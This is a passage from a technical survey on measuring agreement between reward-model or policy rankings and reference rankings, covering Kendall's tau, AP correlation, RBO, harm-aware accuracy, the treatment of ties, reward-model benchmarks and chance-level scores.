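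GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the results, a deliberate choice to keep differences in taste between the two roles from affecting the comparison. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria, also rose, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the last set. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained on the less refined rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined ones kept their gains for much longer.

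### An experiment where top weighting didn't help

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether a top-weighted measure predicts a reward model's usefulness better than Kendall's tau, and found no advantage. A top-weighted measure should predict better if mistakes near the top cause most of the damage.

They trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model in turn defined true quality, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing they measured policy regret, which they define as the gain in true quality from optimising against the imperfect reward model divided by the gain from optimising against the true one. They optimised in two ways, with best-of-1,280 sampling and with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common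 reinforcement learning algorithm) without a KL penalty.

Five ranked responses per prompt gave the following rank correlations with policy regret. The ranges show the variation between test sets drawn at random.

| Measure of the reward model | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
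| Reciprocal rank | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 |
| NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| Accuracy with only two responses | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |

Reciprocal rank here is one divided by the true rank of the response that the reward model puts first. NDCG discounts quality by position, and here it uses each response's true rank as its quality. Neither measure did better than tau, and the differences are too small to show that either did worse. For PPO, NDCG's figure is only 0.028 below tau's. The figures for tau and pairwise accuracy differ by 0.015, even though ties were rare and the two measures carry the same information when there are none.

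The way Wen and colleagues made the reward models probably explains much of this. They flipped labels at random, which should produce mistakes throughout the ranking, so a reward model with more mistakes at the top also has more at the bottom. Yilmaz and colleagues proved that AP correlation and tau are equal in expectation when errors are spread evenly, so an experiment with such errors can't show much benefit from weighting the top. To find a benefit, researchers would need reward models that make similar numbers of mistakes in different parts of the ranking.

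Another of their experiments varied where the test pairs fell in the ranking. They sorted many responses to each prompt by true quality, divided them into bins, and measured accuracy on pairs from particular bins. The most informative pairs matched a high-ranked response with a middle-ranked one for PPO, and a middle-ranked response with a low-ranked one for best-of-N.

The PPO result fits the theorem, but the best-of-N result is harder to explain. Wen and colleagues suggest that best-of-N optimises less aggressively than PPO, so mistakes in the middle matter more. But best-of-1,280 makes half its selections from the top 0.05% of the reward model's ranking, so it should rarely return a middling response. Perhaps pairs from the middle and bottom gave a better estimate of how many labels had been flipped, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

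The predictions depended more on the position of the test responses than on which model wrote them. Using responses from the policy later optimised did not consistently improve the predictions. For a fixed number of responses, ranking more of them per prompt generally predicted regret better than adding prompts. With simulated noisy annotators and a fixed number of pairwise comparisons, that advantage remained for best-of-N but not for PPO.

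### Errors that training ignores or benefits from

These measures all treat a mistake as either harmful or unimportant. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that some mistakes can improve training with policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO.

Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, and raising it makes that response more likely. Policy gradient training changes the logit of response $y$ at the rate

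$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. Training raises the logits of responses that score above average and lowers those of responses that score below it. It also moves faster on responses that the policy already writes often.

One of their simulations has a very good response with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and three bad ones with −1. In the hardest version, the policy starts out writing the mediocre response half the time and the best one only 5% of the time. The formula gives these initial rates of change, with the correct rewards and with a mistaken reward of −1 for the mediocre response:

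| Response | Starting probability | Correct rewards | Mediocre response underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad response | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With correct rewards, the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's. The policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time, and training becomes very slow because the best response rarely appears. The mistaken reward avoids this because it raises only the best response's logit. Shang and colleagues prove that correct rewards can delay training for arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough.

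Their analysis sorts mistakes by their effect on training:

- *Benign* errors make little difference. A wrong score that is still below the policy's average usually doesn't matter, because training pushes the response down anyway. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes doesn't matter much either.
- *Harmful* errors include giving a bad response the highest score. Giving a common bad response a middling score can also slow training down, even if the best response still scores higher.
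- *Beneficial* errors underrate a mediocre response that the policy writes more often than the best one.

The theory covers only a simple kind of policy, trained on a single prompt with exact gradients. In real policies, raising one response's probability also raises that of similar responses, so a mediocre response that resembles the best one may not hinder training.

Shang and colleagues found the same effect in a real language model. They added two instructions to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow both. One scheme gave half the reward for each instruction followed, and the other gave a reward only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, half-rewards could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. With the all-or-nothing scheme, the policy learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest.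 Half-rewards correctly rank a response that follows one instruction above a response that follows neither, but here that correct ranking could keep the policy from learning both.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to change how they score reward models. A test item has a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more worse responses $y^-_k$. Ordinary accuracy counts the item as correct if the reward model scores $y^+$ highest. *Harm-aware accuracy* also counts it as correct if every worse response scores below $\bar V(x)$, the average reward of responses that the starting policy writes to that prompt:

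$$\max_k r(x,y^-_k) \;<\; \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\;\bar V(x)\big\}$$

It does not penalize a misordered pair when training would make the worse response less likely anyway. This acts as a cut-off whose position depends on the policy rather than on a fixed rank.

The rule is too lenient when the reward model scores the best available response just below a terrible one and both score below average. It counts the item as correct even though training will make the best response less likely.

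To test the measure, they trained each of four small language models with 13 public reward models, using prompts from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model stood in for true quality. The table gives the rank correlation, calculated from their results, between each kind of accuracy and the improvement in true quality. It also gives the share of the largest possible improvement that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

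| Policy | Correlation, ordinary → harm-aware | Improvement lost, ordinary → harm-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 → 0.29 | 26% → 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 → about 0.4 | 18% → 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 → −0.18 | 16% → 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 → 0.34 | 3% → 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly helped with the two Llama models. It could hardly help with Qwen, because almost no test response scored below the average for this untrained base model's own responses, which left almost no ranking errors to discount. Shang and colleagues report that no correlation in this experiment reached 0.4, and with only 13 reward models, even the larger changes may be partly due to chance. Weighting the test pairs by how likely the policy was to write them gave no consistent improvement.

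How much a reward model helps depends heavily on the policy being trained. InternLM2-1.8B had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8%, the sixth highest, but training OLMo on it gave the largest improvement of all 13 reward models. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on it, a judge model preferred the result to the untrained model less than 1% of the time. No measure that depends only on the reward model's ranking of fixed responses could have predicted both results. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy, 77.8%, but gave the second-largest improvement for both OLMo and Llama-3.2-3B.

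### How these results fit together

In the running example, a mistake can raise average quality without contradicting Zhang and colleagues' theorem. Suppose A to E have true qualities of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the starting policy writes each equally often, and training reaches the exact optimum at $\beta = 1$. One reward model puts B last, and another puts E second. AP correlation here uses positions in the reward model's ranking, and harm-aware accuracy is the share of all ten pairs that count as correct.

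| Reward model's order | Scores for A to E | Kendall's tau | AP correlation | Harm-aware accuracy | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.45 |
| A C D E B | 4, −1, 2, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 3.59 |
| A E B C D | 4, 3, 2, 1, 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.7 | 2.51 |

Both mistaken reward models have a tau of 0.4 and put the best response first. Underrating B raises average quality slightly, since B's quality of 3 is below the 3.45 that the policy would otherwise average. Overrating E lowers average quality a lot. AP correlation and harm-aware accuracy score the reward model that underrates B above the one that overrates E, but neither measure shows that underrating B leads to higher average quality than the correct reward model does.

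Underrating B also moves the policy further from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 0.98 instead of 0.61. The correct reward model with $\beta = 0.7$ reaches an average quality of 3.69 at a KL divergence of 0.89, so the correct ranking is still the best at equal KL divergence, as the theorem requires. Shang and colleagues instead compare progress over training time. Training with a correct ranking can give the best final policy but take far longer to reach it.

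The correlations differ so much between studies partly because the reward models do. Wen and colleagues built reward models that differed mainly in how many labels had been flipped, so one number could describe them fairly well. When they trained reward models on different parts of the data in a side experiment, accuracy predicted regret much less well. Shang and colleagues' 13 public models differed in design, size and training data, but their ordinary accuracies all lay between 78% and 86%. With accuracies that close, other differences between the models could easily determine which one trains the better policy.

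The amount of optimisation also matters. At $\beta = 1$ in Zhang and colleagues' formula, mistakes in the top and bottom halves do almost the same damage, so equal weights would be reasonable. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO to keep the policy closer to its starting point. The rank correlation between accuracy and regret rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a moderate one.

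### How benchmarks score reward models

Most benchmarks report plain accuracy. The original RewardBench used pairs of responses, so guessing scored 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by giving the reward model four responses to each prompt, usually one right and three wrong. The model gets credit only if it scores the right one highest, so the benchmark measures top-1 accuracy, and guessing scores 25%.

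The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six area scores. In the last area, where a question might ask for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model's result depends partly on whether it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The best reward model tested scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

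Malik and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict performance on seven other benchmarks, using 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt. Average performance had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Another benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), also found that reward models with higher scores gave larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted PPO results less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Those with very low scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of similar quality. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top score. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using that reward model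 itself.

Base models can't be the whole explanation, because InternLM2 belongs to neither the OLMo nor the Llama family yet had opposite effects on the two. The prompts also matter. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 data instead of the training prompts, accuracy correlated negatively with improvement.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of preference training, makes the general point that a reward model must be reliable on the responses that training will steer the policy toward, not only accurate on unseen pairs.

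A reward model's accuracy can also be measured on pairs where both responses are good. *Personalized RewardBench* pairs an answer that suits a particular user with one that ignores that user's wishes. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The best reward model chose correctly at most 76% of the time in any subject area. Scores on the benchmark predicted best-of-N and PPO results better than scores on earlier benchmarks of personal preference did.

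Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tried replacing accuracy with a measure of the top of the ranking. Best-of-64 takes about half of its selections from the top 1% of the reward model's ranking, a region that average accuracy barely reflects. Their statistic is the average true quality of the top-scored responses minus that of all responses. A negative value means that the top-scored responses are worse, on average, than randomly drawn ones.

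One test of the statistic used public data with 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five tasks. If the statistic was negative on one half of the data, the number of responses was limited, and the other half showed whether the limit helped. The statistic predicted this reliably, but only about as well as ordinary rank accuracy. Drawing more responses rarely made results worse, and did so only in code generation. In simulations, though, a reward model with a rank accuracy of 0.83 could still make results worse as the number of responses grew. Top-focused tests therefore seem most useful as an additional check for developers who plan to draw many responses.

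### From reward models to policies

These findings don't apply directly to a policy's own ranking. Training magnifies differences between a reward model's scores, whereas ordinary sampling uses the policy's probabilities as they are. The loss from a swap in the policy's ranking is the probability gap times the quality gap, with no factor of $e^{u/\beta}$.

An error that is harmless in a reward model may matter in a finished policy. If a reward model ranks responses D and E in the wrong order but scores both below average, training makes both less likely. If a finished policy still writes E 5% of the time, users will see it that often.

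The results carry over better when a program sharpens the policy's distribution. Raising whole-response probabilities to the power $\alpha$ has the same effect as ideal training with $\log\pi$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(\alpha-1)$. A whole-response temperature of 0.5 corresponds to $\beta = 1$, and 0.25 to $\beta = 1/3$. As the temperature falls, mistakes among the policy's most probable responses matter more, as do mistakes among a reward model's highest-scored responses in heavier training. The exact weights in Zhang and colleagues' theorem still don't apply, because log-probabilities aren't spread evenly.

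A developer can also use a DPO-trained policy as a reward model by scoring responses with its implicit reward. The findings then apply to the ranking by implicit reward, which may differ from the ranking by probability.

None of these studies measured rare harms. They judged policies by average quality or win rate, which can hide changes in the low-quality tail. Under the theorem's assumptions with $\beta = 0.2$, moving a small group of harmful responses from the 2nd percentile of the reward model's ranking to the 10th makes them about 1.5 times as likely after training, but would hardly change the win rate.

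## How ties change each measure

The reference ranking in the running example puts all five responses in a strict order, but real reference rankings often contain ties. A judge model that grades answers from 1 to 10 will give many of them the same grade. Raters may have no preference between two answers, or may split evenly. A rubric ties any two answers that meet the same criteria, as happened with two strong medical answers in Zhang and colleagues' work.

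Ties are very common in expert ratings of machine translation. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examined ratings that add up a translation's errors. When two systems translated the same English sentence into German, the translations had equal scores 53% of the time, mostly because neither contained an error. Tie rates vary more among automatic scores. GPT-4, prompted to grade translations, gave equal scores to between 47% and 70% of pairs, depending on the languages, while two programs that produce continuous scores tied at most 1.3% of pairs.

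Reward models also produce continuous scores, but rounding can make them tie. In the data that Haldar and colleagues built, 444 of the 3,854 complete candidate sets (11.5%) contained an exact tie, because the reward model ran in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rewards of 18.03 and 18.05 both become 18.

A policy's own scores almost never tie, because each is a sum of many token log-probabilities and two different texts are very unlikely to have the same sum. The exceptions come from rounding or from software that converts log-probabilities back into probabilities. Single-precision arithmetic replaces anything below about $e^{-103}$ with zero, so two texts with probabilities of $e^{-150}$ and $e^{-170}$ would appear to tie. Comparing log-probabilities avoids this. In most policy tests, then, only the reference ranking has ties.

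### Equal quality or unknown order

*The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) quotes Kendall on the two meanings a tie can have. Either "the objects really are indistinguishable", or they differ in a way the observer can't detect.

If A and B are equally good, users lose nothing whichever one the policy ranks higher. If one is better but nobody knows which, the policy's ranking may be right or wrong, and the natural score is the average of the scores for those two cases. The medical answers were a tie of the second kind, since a better rubric separated them. When four raters split two against two, the tie could be of either kind.

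The standard corrections for ties assume that tied items have an order that isn't known. Urbano and Marrero mention a stricter reading, under which ranking one truly equal item above another is an error, but leave it to future work. That rule could suit a policy's implicit reward, because ideal training gives equally rewarded responses equal log-ratios. It doesn't suit plain probabilities, because a policy may reasonably write one of two equally good texts more often than the other.

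### Tau-a and tau-b

Let $C$ and $D$ again be the numbers of correctly ordered and misordered pairs, and $N$ the number of all pairs. A pair that ties in either ranking is neither correct nor misordered. If $T_1$ pairs tie in the first ranking and $T_2$ in the second, the two usual versions of Kendall's tau are

$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{N}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_1)(N-T_2)}}$$

Tau-a equals the average tau over every way of breaking the ties. Kendall meant it for testing an observer against a true order. Tau-b is for comparing two observers when neither is the authority. Its denominator is smaller, to account for the pairs each observer tied.

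Suppose the reference ties A and B, and the policy ranks B A C D E. The policy orders nine of the ten pairs correctly, and the tied pair has no correct order. Tau-a is 9/10, or 0.90, halfway between the 0.80 it would be if the reference ranked A above B and the 1 it would be if the reference ranked B above A. Tau-b is $9/\sqrt{9\times 10}$, or about 0.95. Dropping the tied pair gives 9/9, or 1. All three results stay the same if the reference instead ties D and E and the policy ranks A B C E D.

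When the judge's grades contain ties and the policy's ranking has none, neither tau-a nor tau-b can reach 1. Their maximum values fall quickly as ties accumulate. If a judge grades five responses 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3, only six of the ten pairs have an order, so a policy that gets all six right has a tau-a of 0.60 and a tau-b of 0.77. Two policies tested on the same prompts can still be compared because they have the same maximum. Comparing averages from two datasets, or from a coarse judge and a fine one, can be badly misleading because the maximums may differ.

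### Ties at the top and at the bottom

The position of the tie matters for a top-weighted measure. The table gives each measure's scores from breaking the tie against the policy and in its favour, with their average in brackets.

| Measure | A and B tie, policy ranks B A C D E | D and E tie, policy ranks A B C E D |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.80 or 1 (0.90) | 0.80 or 1 (0.90) |
| Weighted tau | 0.67 or 1 (0.84) | 0.90 or 1 (0.95) |
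| AP correlation | 0.50 or 1 (0.75) | 0.875 or 1 (0.94) |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.90 or 1 (0.95) | 0.98 or 1 (0.99) |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 0.50 or 1 (0.75) | 0.98 or 1 (0.99) |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 or 1 (0.50) | 1 |

A tie between D and E hardly affects any of the top-weighted measures, but a tie between A and B can halve the score on some of them. Larger tied groups have a bigger effect. If a rubric gives A, B and C full marks and the policy orders every other pair correctly, the policy's AP correlation can range from 0 to 1, depending on how a program breaks the tie. If C, D and E are tied instead, the range is 0.58 to 1. Tau ranges from 0.4 to 1 in both cases.

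Ties are awkward for top-weighted measures because they are likely at the top of a ranking of language model responses. Two excellent answers can both satisfy a rubric, while a terrible answer is usually easy to distinguish from the others. A top-weighted measure then puts most of its weight on comparisons between responses that are tied in the reference.

NDCG avoids the problem when the ties are in the reference. It is computed from quality scores, so if A and B have equal quality, swapping them changes nothing and policy 1 scores 1. NDCG therefore treats every tie as real equality, even when the judge was too coarse to distinguish the responses.

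### Two forms of AP correlation

Urbano and Marrero derived AP correlation's counterparts to tau-a and tau-b. Their first form is for a ranking under test that has ties and a true ranking that has none. A coarse judge checked against a careful human ranking would be such a case. Like tau-a, it averages over every way of breaking the ties. Trying them all would be slow, since ten tied items can go in 3.6 million orders, so they found a direct formula. Let $p_i$ be the first position that item $i$'s tied group occupies, let $t_i$ be the group's size, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 for a correctly ordered pair and 0 otherwise. Then

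$$\tau_{AP,a} = \frac{2}{n-1}\left(\sum_{i=t_1+1}^{n}\sum_{j<p_i} c_{ij}\,\frac{1}{t_i}\sum_{k=1}^{t_i}\frac{1}{p_i+k-2} \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2t_i}\sum_{k=1}^{t_i-1}\frac{k}{p_i+k-1}\right) - 1$$

The formula for AP correlation averaged over all ways of breaking ties has two parts. The first compares each item with those above its tied group, averaging over the item's possible positions. The second covers pairs within a group, which are in the correct order half the time. In Urbano and Marrero's example, the true order is A to F, and an observer ranks C first, A second, then B, D and F tied, then E. Breaking the tie in all six ways gives AP correlations from 0.09 to 0.32, with an average of 0.21.

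In a policy test, the ties are in the reference instead, which makes the average easier to calculate. The policy ranking is strict and determines the positions, so each tied pair counts as half right. For the policy ranking B A C D E, with A and B tied in the reference, the term for second place is 1/2, the other three terms are 1, and AP correlation is 0.75.

The second form is for two rankings with equal standing. It compares each item only with those above its whole tied group:

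$$\tau_{AP,ties} = \frac{2}{n-t_1}\sum_{i=t_1+1}^{n}\frac{1}{p_i-1}\sum_{j<p_i}c_{ij} \;-\; 1$$

The user calculates this once with positions from each ranking and averages the two values. In the running example, positions from the policy ranking give 0.50 and positions from the reference give 1, so the average is 0.75, as with the first form. The two forms don't always give the same value.

In the second formula, a pair that ties only in the other ranking has $c_{ij} = 0$, the same as a misordered pair, so it lowers the score just as much. This is why the first direction gives 0.50, the same score as if the pair were misordered. Urbano and Marrero's own worked example treats such pairs the same way. The formula therefore doesn't quite achieve their aim that a tie should neither reward nor penalise anyone.

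The two forms also differ when a judge ties all the responses. The first gives 0, because the judge does no better than chance, and the second is undefined, because there are no untied pairs to compare.

### Weighted tau with ties

Vigna designed weighted tau with ties in mind. In the Wikipedia data, 99.95% of pages had the same number of incoming links as some other page, so any arbitrary way of breaking ties would have decided much of the result. Vigna's solution extends tau-b. A tied pair adds nothing to the numerator, and the denominator uses only the weight of the untied pairs in each ranking. If $W$ is the total weight of all pairs and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the pairs that tie in each ranking, then

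$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_{ij}}{\sqrt{(W-W_1)(W-W_2)}}$$

with $s_{ij} = 0$ for a pair that ties in either ranking.

Weights depend on positions, and tied items don't have separate positions. Vigna breaks ties in each ranking by the order in the other, computes the coefficient once with weights from each ranking, and averages the two results. In the example, the tied items A and B take the policy's order, and their pair has 1.5 of the total weight of 9.13. Weighted tau is then $\sqrt{7.63/9.13}$, or 0.91. If D and E are tied instead, it is 0.98.

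Vigna notes that the same method would extend AP correlation to ties, but that the result could no longer be interpreted as a probability. Urbano and Marrero's first form can still be interpreted that way.

### Three versions of RBO

RBO depends on which items are in the first $d$ places, and a tie can make that unclear. Webber and colleagues give every tied item the top position in its group, as in sport, where two runners can share second place. Corsi and Urbano call this version RBO-w and add two others that treat the order of tied items as unknown.

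Both of the new versions use fractions. If a tied group occupies positions $t$ to $b$, and depth $d$ falls inside it, each member counts as present to the extent

$$c = \frac{d-t+1}{b-t+1}$$

which is the share of tie-breaks that would put it within the first $d$ places. Members of a group that lies wholly above the cut count as 1, and those below it as 0. RBO-a multiplies each item's two fractions, adds up the products and divides by $d$, which gives the average over all tie-breaks. RBO-b has the same numerator but a smaller denominator, $\sqrt{\sum c_1^2}\sqrt{\sum c_2^2}$, to allow for the information that the ties removed. It gives any ranking a score of 1 with itself, and is never lower than RBO-a.

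For the tie between A and B, only depth 1 is in doubt:

| Version | Agreement at depth 1 | RBO, $p = 0.5$ | RBO, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBO-w (both share first place) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| RBO-a (average over tie-breaks) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| RBO-b (corrected for lost information) | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

All three versions score at least 0.99 when the tie is between D and E.

Corsi and Urbano recommend RBO-w when a tie means equality. But even RBO-w gives this policy less than 1, because the policy ranks one of A and B above the other and the reference ties them. A policy that can't produce ties will always lose some of its score when the reference has a tie near the top. If A and B are equally good, it is fairer to break the tie in the policy's order, which gives a score of 1 on every measure in the earlier table. But a judge who ties everything would then give every policy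 a perfect score, so the number of ties has to be reported too.

Corsi and Urbano tested how much the choice matters in practice, using search results submitted to TREC's web track from 2009 to 2014. Ties appeared in 72% of the rankings. The two researchers compared pairs of systems from the same research group, which gave 9,256 pairs of rankings with ties. The new versions differed from ordinary RBO by more than 0.01 in about 12% of cases, and by more than 0.1 in about 4%. In a few cases the difference was close to 1, the largest possible. The biggest differences mostly came from rankings where nearly everything tied or the ties were near the top.

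In 100,000 pairs of artificial rankings with ties at random positions, about 70% of the scores changed by more than 0.01. Candidate sets are much shorter than either kind of list, so neither percentage applies to them directly. However, a tie near the top can only matter more when there are five items.

Corsi and Urbano show that breaking ties by document number, a common shortcut, inflates RBO because both rankings then list the tied documents in the same artificial order. A similar problem arises in policy tests if a program lists candidates by the model that wrote them and its sorting keeps tied items in their original order. Every tie then goes to the model listed first, so a policy that favors that model's style would get a higher agreement score.

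### The dispute in machine translation

Translation researchers have argued about ties for longer than alignment researchers have. The annual WMT conference tests automatic metrics, programs that score translations, and has used several versions of tau to measure how well they agree with human ratings. Deutsch and colleagues object that none of these versions gives a metric credit for assigning the same score to two equally good translations.

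Suppose six translations have 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 errors. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets a single pair wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it separates all six pairs of perfect translations. Tau-b is 0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second. Deutsch and colleagues prefer a pairwise accuracy that counts a correctly predicted tie as a success:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{\text{both}}}{N}$$

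where $T_{\text{both}}$ is the number of pairs that tie in both rankings. The first metric then scores 93% and the second 60%.

This would be unfair to metrics with continuous scores, which hardly ever produce ties. *Tie calibration* therefore treats any two translations as tied if their scores differ by less than a threshold $\epsilon$. Each metric's $\epsilon$ is the value that gives it the highest accuracy on the test data.

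The choice of measure moved some metrics a long way among the 18 in the English–German comparison:

| Metric | Tau-b | Tau with metric ties as errors | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 grades | 1st | 15th | 6th |
| MaTESe (counts errors) | 2nd | 16th | 4th |
| Metric-X (continuous) | 4th | 1st | 1st |

The middle column shows a version that WMT used for years. It penalizes ties so heavily that breaking them at random could have raised MaTESe's score from −0.46 to about 0.15.

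Tau-b has a different flaw in that it is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score. Researchers left those sentences out of the average, so a metric could improve its average by giving tied scores to a sentence whose translations it would otherwise rank poorly. MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X had the higher tau-b, by 0.296 to 0.281.

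Tie calibration has its own problems, several of which Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge. A threshold chosen on one year's Chinese–English data worked poorly on another year's, probably because the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%. The ties also aren't transitive, since one score can tie with a second and the second with a third while the first and third differ. A metric that calls every pair a tie scores 53.4%, not far below the best metric's 60.5%.

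*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Perrella and colleagues as evidence that tie calibration is unreliable. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) reply to the earlier proposal, which Deutsch also co-wrote. They object that calibrated accuracy ignores the size of differences, so a trivial error counts as much as a serious one. Their replacement pools the score differences between translations of the same sentence over all sentences, then correlates the metric's differences with the human ones.

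One metric uses only the translation, not the original sentence, so it can't measure whether the meaning is right. Calibrated accuracy ranked it 6th of 26, and the new measure ranked it 16th. In another comparison, calibrated accuracy ranked two fresh rounds of human ratings 5th and 8th, behind several programs, while the new measure ranked them 1st and 2nd. This is decent evidence against calibrated accuracy, although it depends on the assumption that human ratings should rank highest. However, a single extreme score can distort the new measure more than it distorts calibrated accuracy.

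The case for rewarding correct ties is weaker for policies than for translation metrics. A translation metric is meant to measure quality, so scoring two equally good translations differently is a mistake. A policy's probabilities determine what it writes, and users are no worse off if it favors one of two equally good answers. The case is stronger for reward models than for policies, for example on RewardBench 2's questions with several right answers.

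### What alignment tests do with ties

Chen and colleagues count a pair as correct if the policy gives the better response at least as much probability as the worse one. Under this rule, a policy that made all responses equally likely would have an accuracy of 100%. With real policies, the rule is harmless as long as the program compares log-probabilities. If the program instead compares probabilities that have rounded to zero, it counts each false tie as correct.

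A separate rule applies to Alpaca Farm pairs on which the raters split evenly. The policy is counted as right if its two probabilities differ by less than 0.01. Whole responses usually pass automatically, because both probabilities are usually far smaller than 0.01. Including the tied pairs should therefore raise accuracy, yet Zephyr's fell from 42.1% to 36.4%, and the other models' fell by nearly the same proportion. Accuracy would fall this much if about one pair in seven were tied and every tied pair were counted as wrong, perhaps because the program compared log-probabilities instead of probabilities.

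The length-normalised figures are odder. Including ties lowered the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B from 55.6% to 15.8%, but only one pair in seven was tied, so accuracy should have fallen no lower than about 48%. The program may also have applied the tolerance to pairs on which the raters did have a preference. The accuracies without ties are much safer to use, but they leave out the prompts where people found it hardest to choose.

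The exact-match accuracy for prompts with more than two responses assumes that the reference ranking has no ties. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 graded four responses per prompt, no model matched more than 3.5% of the rankings, although random orders would match 4.2% of rankings without ties. Ties could be part of the reason, because a policy that never ties responses can't match a ranking that contains ties, however well it orders the other responses.

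Haldar and colleagues avoided ties by requiring a gap of at least 0.5 between neighbouring rewards. This removed 1,575 of the complete candidate sets. Only 444 of the removed sets contained an exact tie, while the other 1,131 had no ties but at least one gap smaller than 0.5.

After filtering, every misordered pair contradicts a definite difference in reward. But most of the close calls were probably among the good responses, since four of the five sources had average rewards between 16.7 and 18.7 before filtering, while the weak model averaged 4.0. The filter therefore removed many of the prompts on which choosing the best response is hardest, which are the prompts a top-weighted measure is meant for. It also changed the mix of prompts. It kept 43% of the 1,200 from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, and 69% of the 500 from FalseQA, which asks questions with false premises.

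Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that 62% of people would prefer the higher-scored response, so it isn't proof of a real difference either. A stricter threshold would give more certainty but remove even more prompts, because one close pair is enough to discard a whole set. Dropping only the close pairs, as Cormack and Lynam did with search systems, would remove one comparison from such a set instead of all ten.

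## Chance levels and sampling noise

Dropping close pairs or whole prompts leaves fewer comparisons, so chance has more effect on an agreement score. To judge a score, a researcher needs to know the average score for a policy whose ordering is unrelated to response quality, and how far chance could move that policy's score from the average.

### What a random order scores

If a policy orders the candidates at random, it orders each pair correctly half the time, so pairwise accuracy averages 0.5 and tau averages 0. AP correlation and Vigna's weighted tau also average 0, because their weights come from one ranking at a time and every weighted pair is equally likely to be right or wrong. Top-1 accuracy averages $1/n$ with $n$ candidates, or 20% with five.

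RBO doesn't centre on zero. A random order puts any given response in its first $d$ places with probability $d/n$, so agreement at depth $d$ averages $d/n$. Beyond depth $n$ it is always 1. The average RBO is therefore

$$(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n}p^{d-1}\,\frac{d}{n} \;+\; p^n \;=\; \frac{1-p^n}{n(1-p)}$$

With five candidates and $p = 0.9$, the first four depths contribute 0.020, 0.036, 0.049 and 0.058. The remaining depths contribute their full weight of 0.656, which brings the average to 0.82. At $p = 0.5$ the average is 0.39.

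Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, write that they know of no such reference value for RBO, which makes its scores hard to interpret. A student poster by Dragnev lists $p$, list length and the share of items in common as factors that affect this value. A fixed candidate set is a simpler case because both lists contain the same items, so the value depends only on $p$ and $n$.

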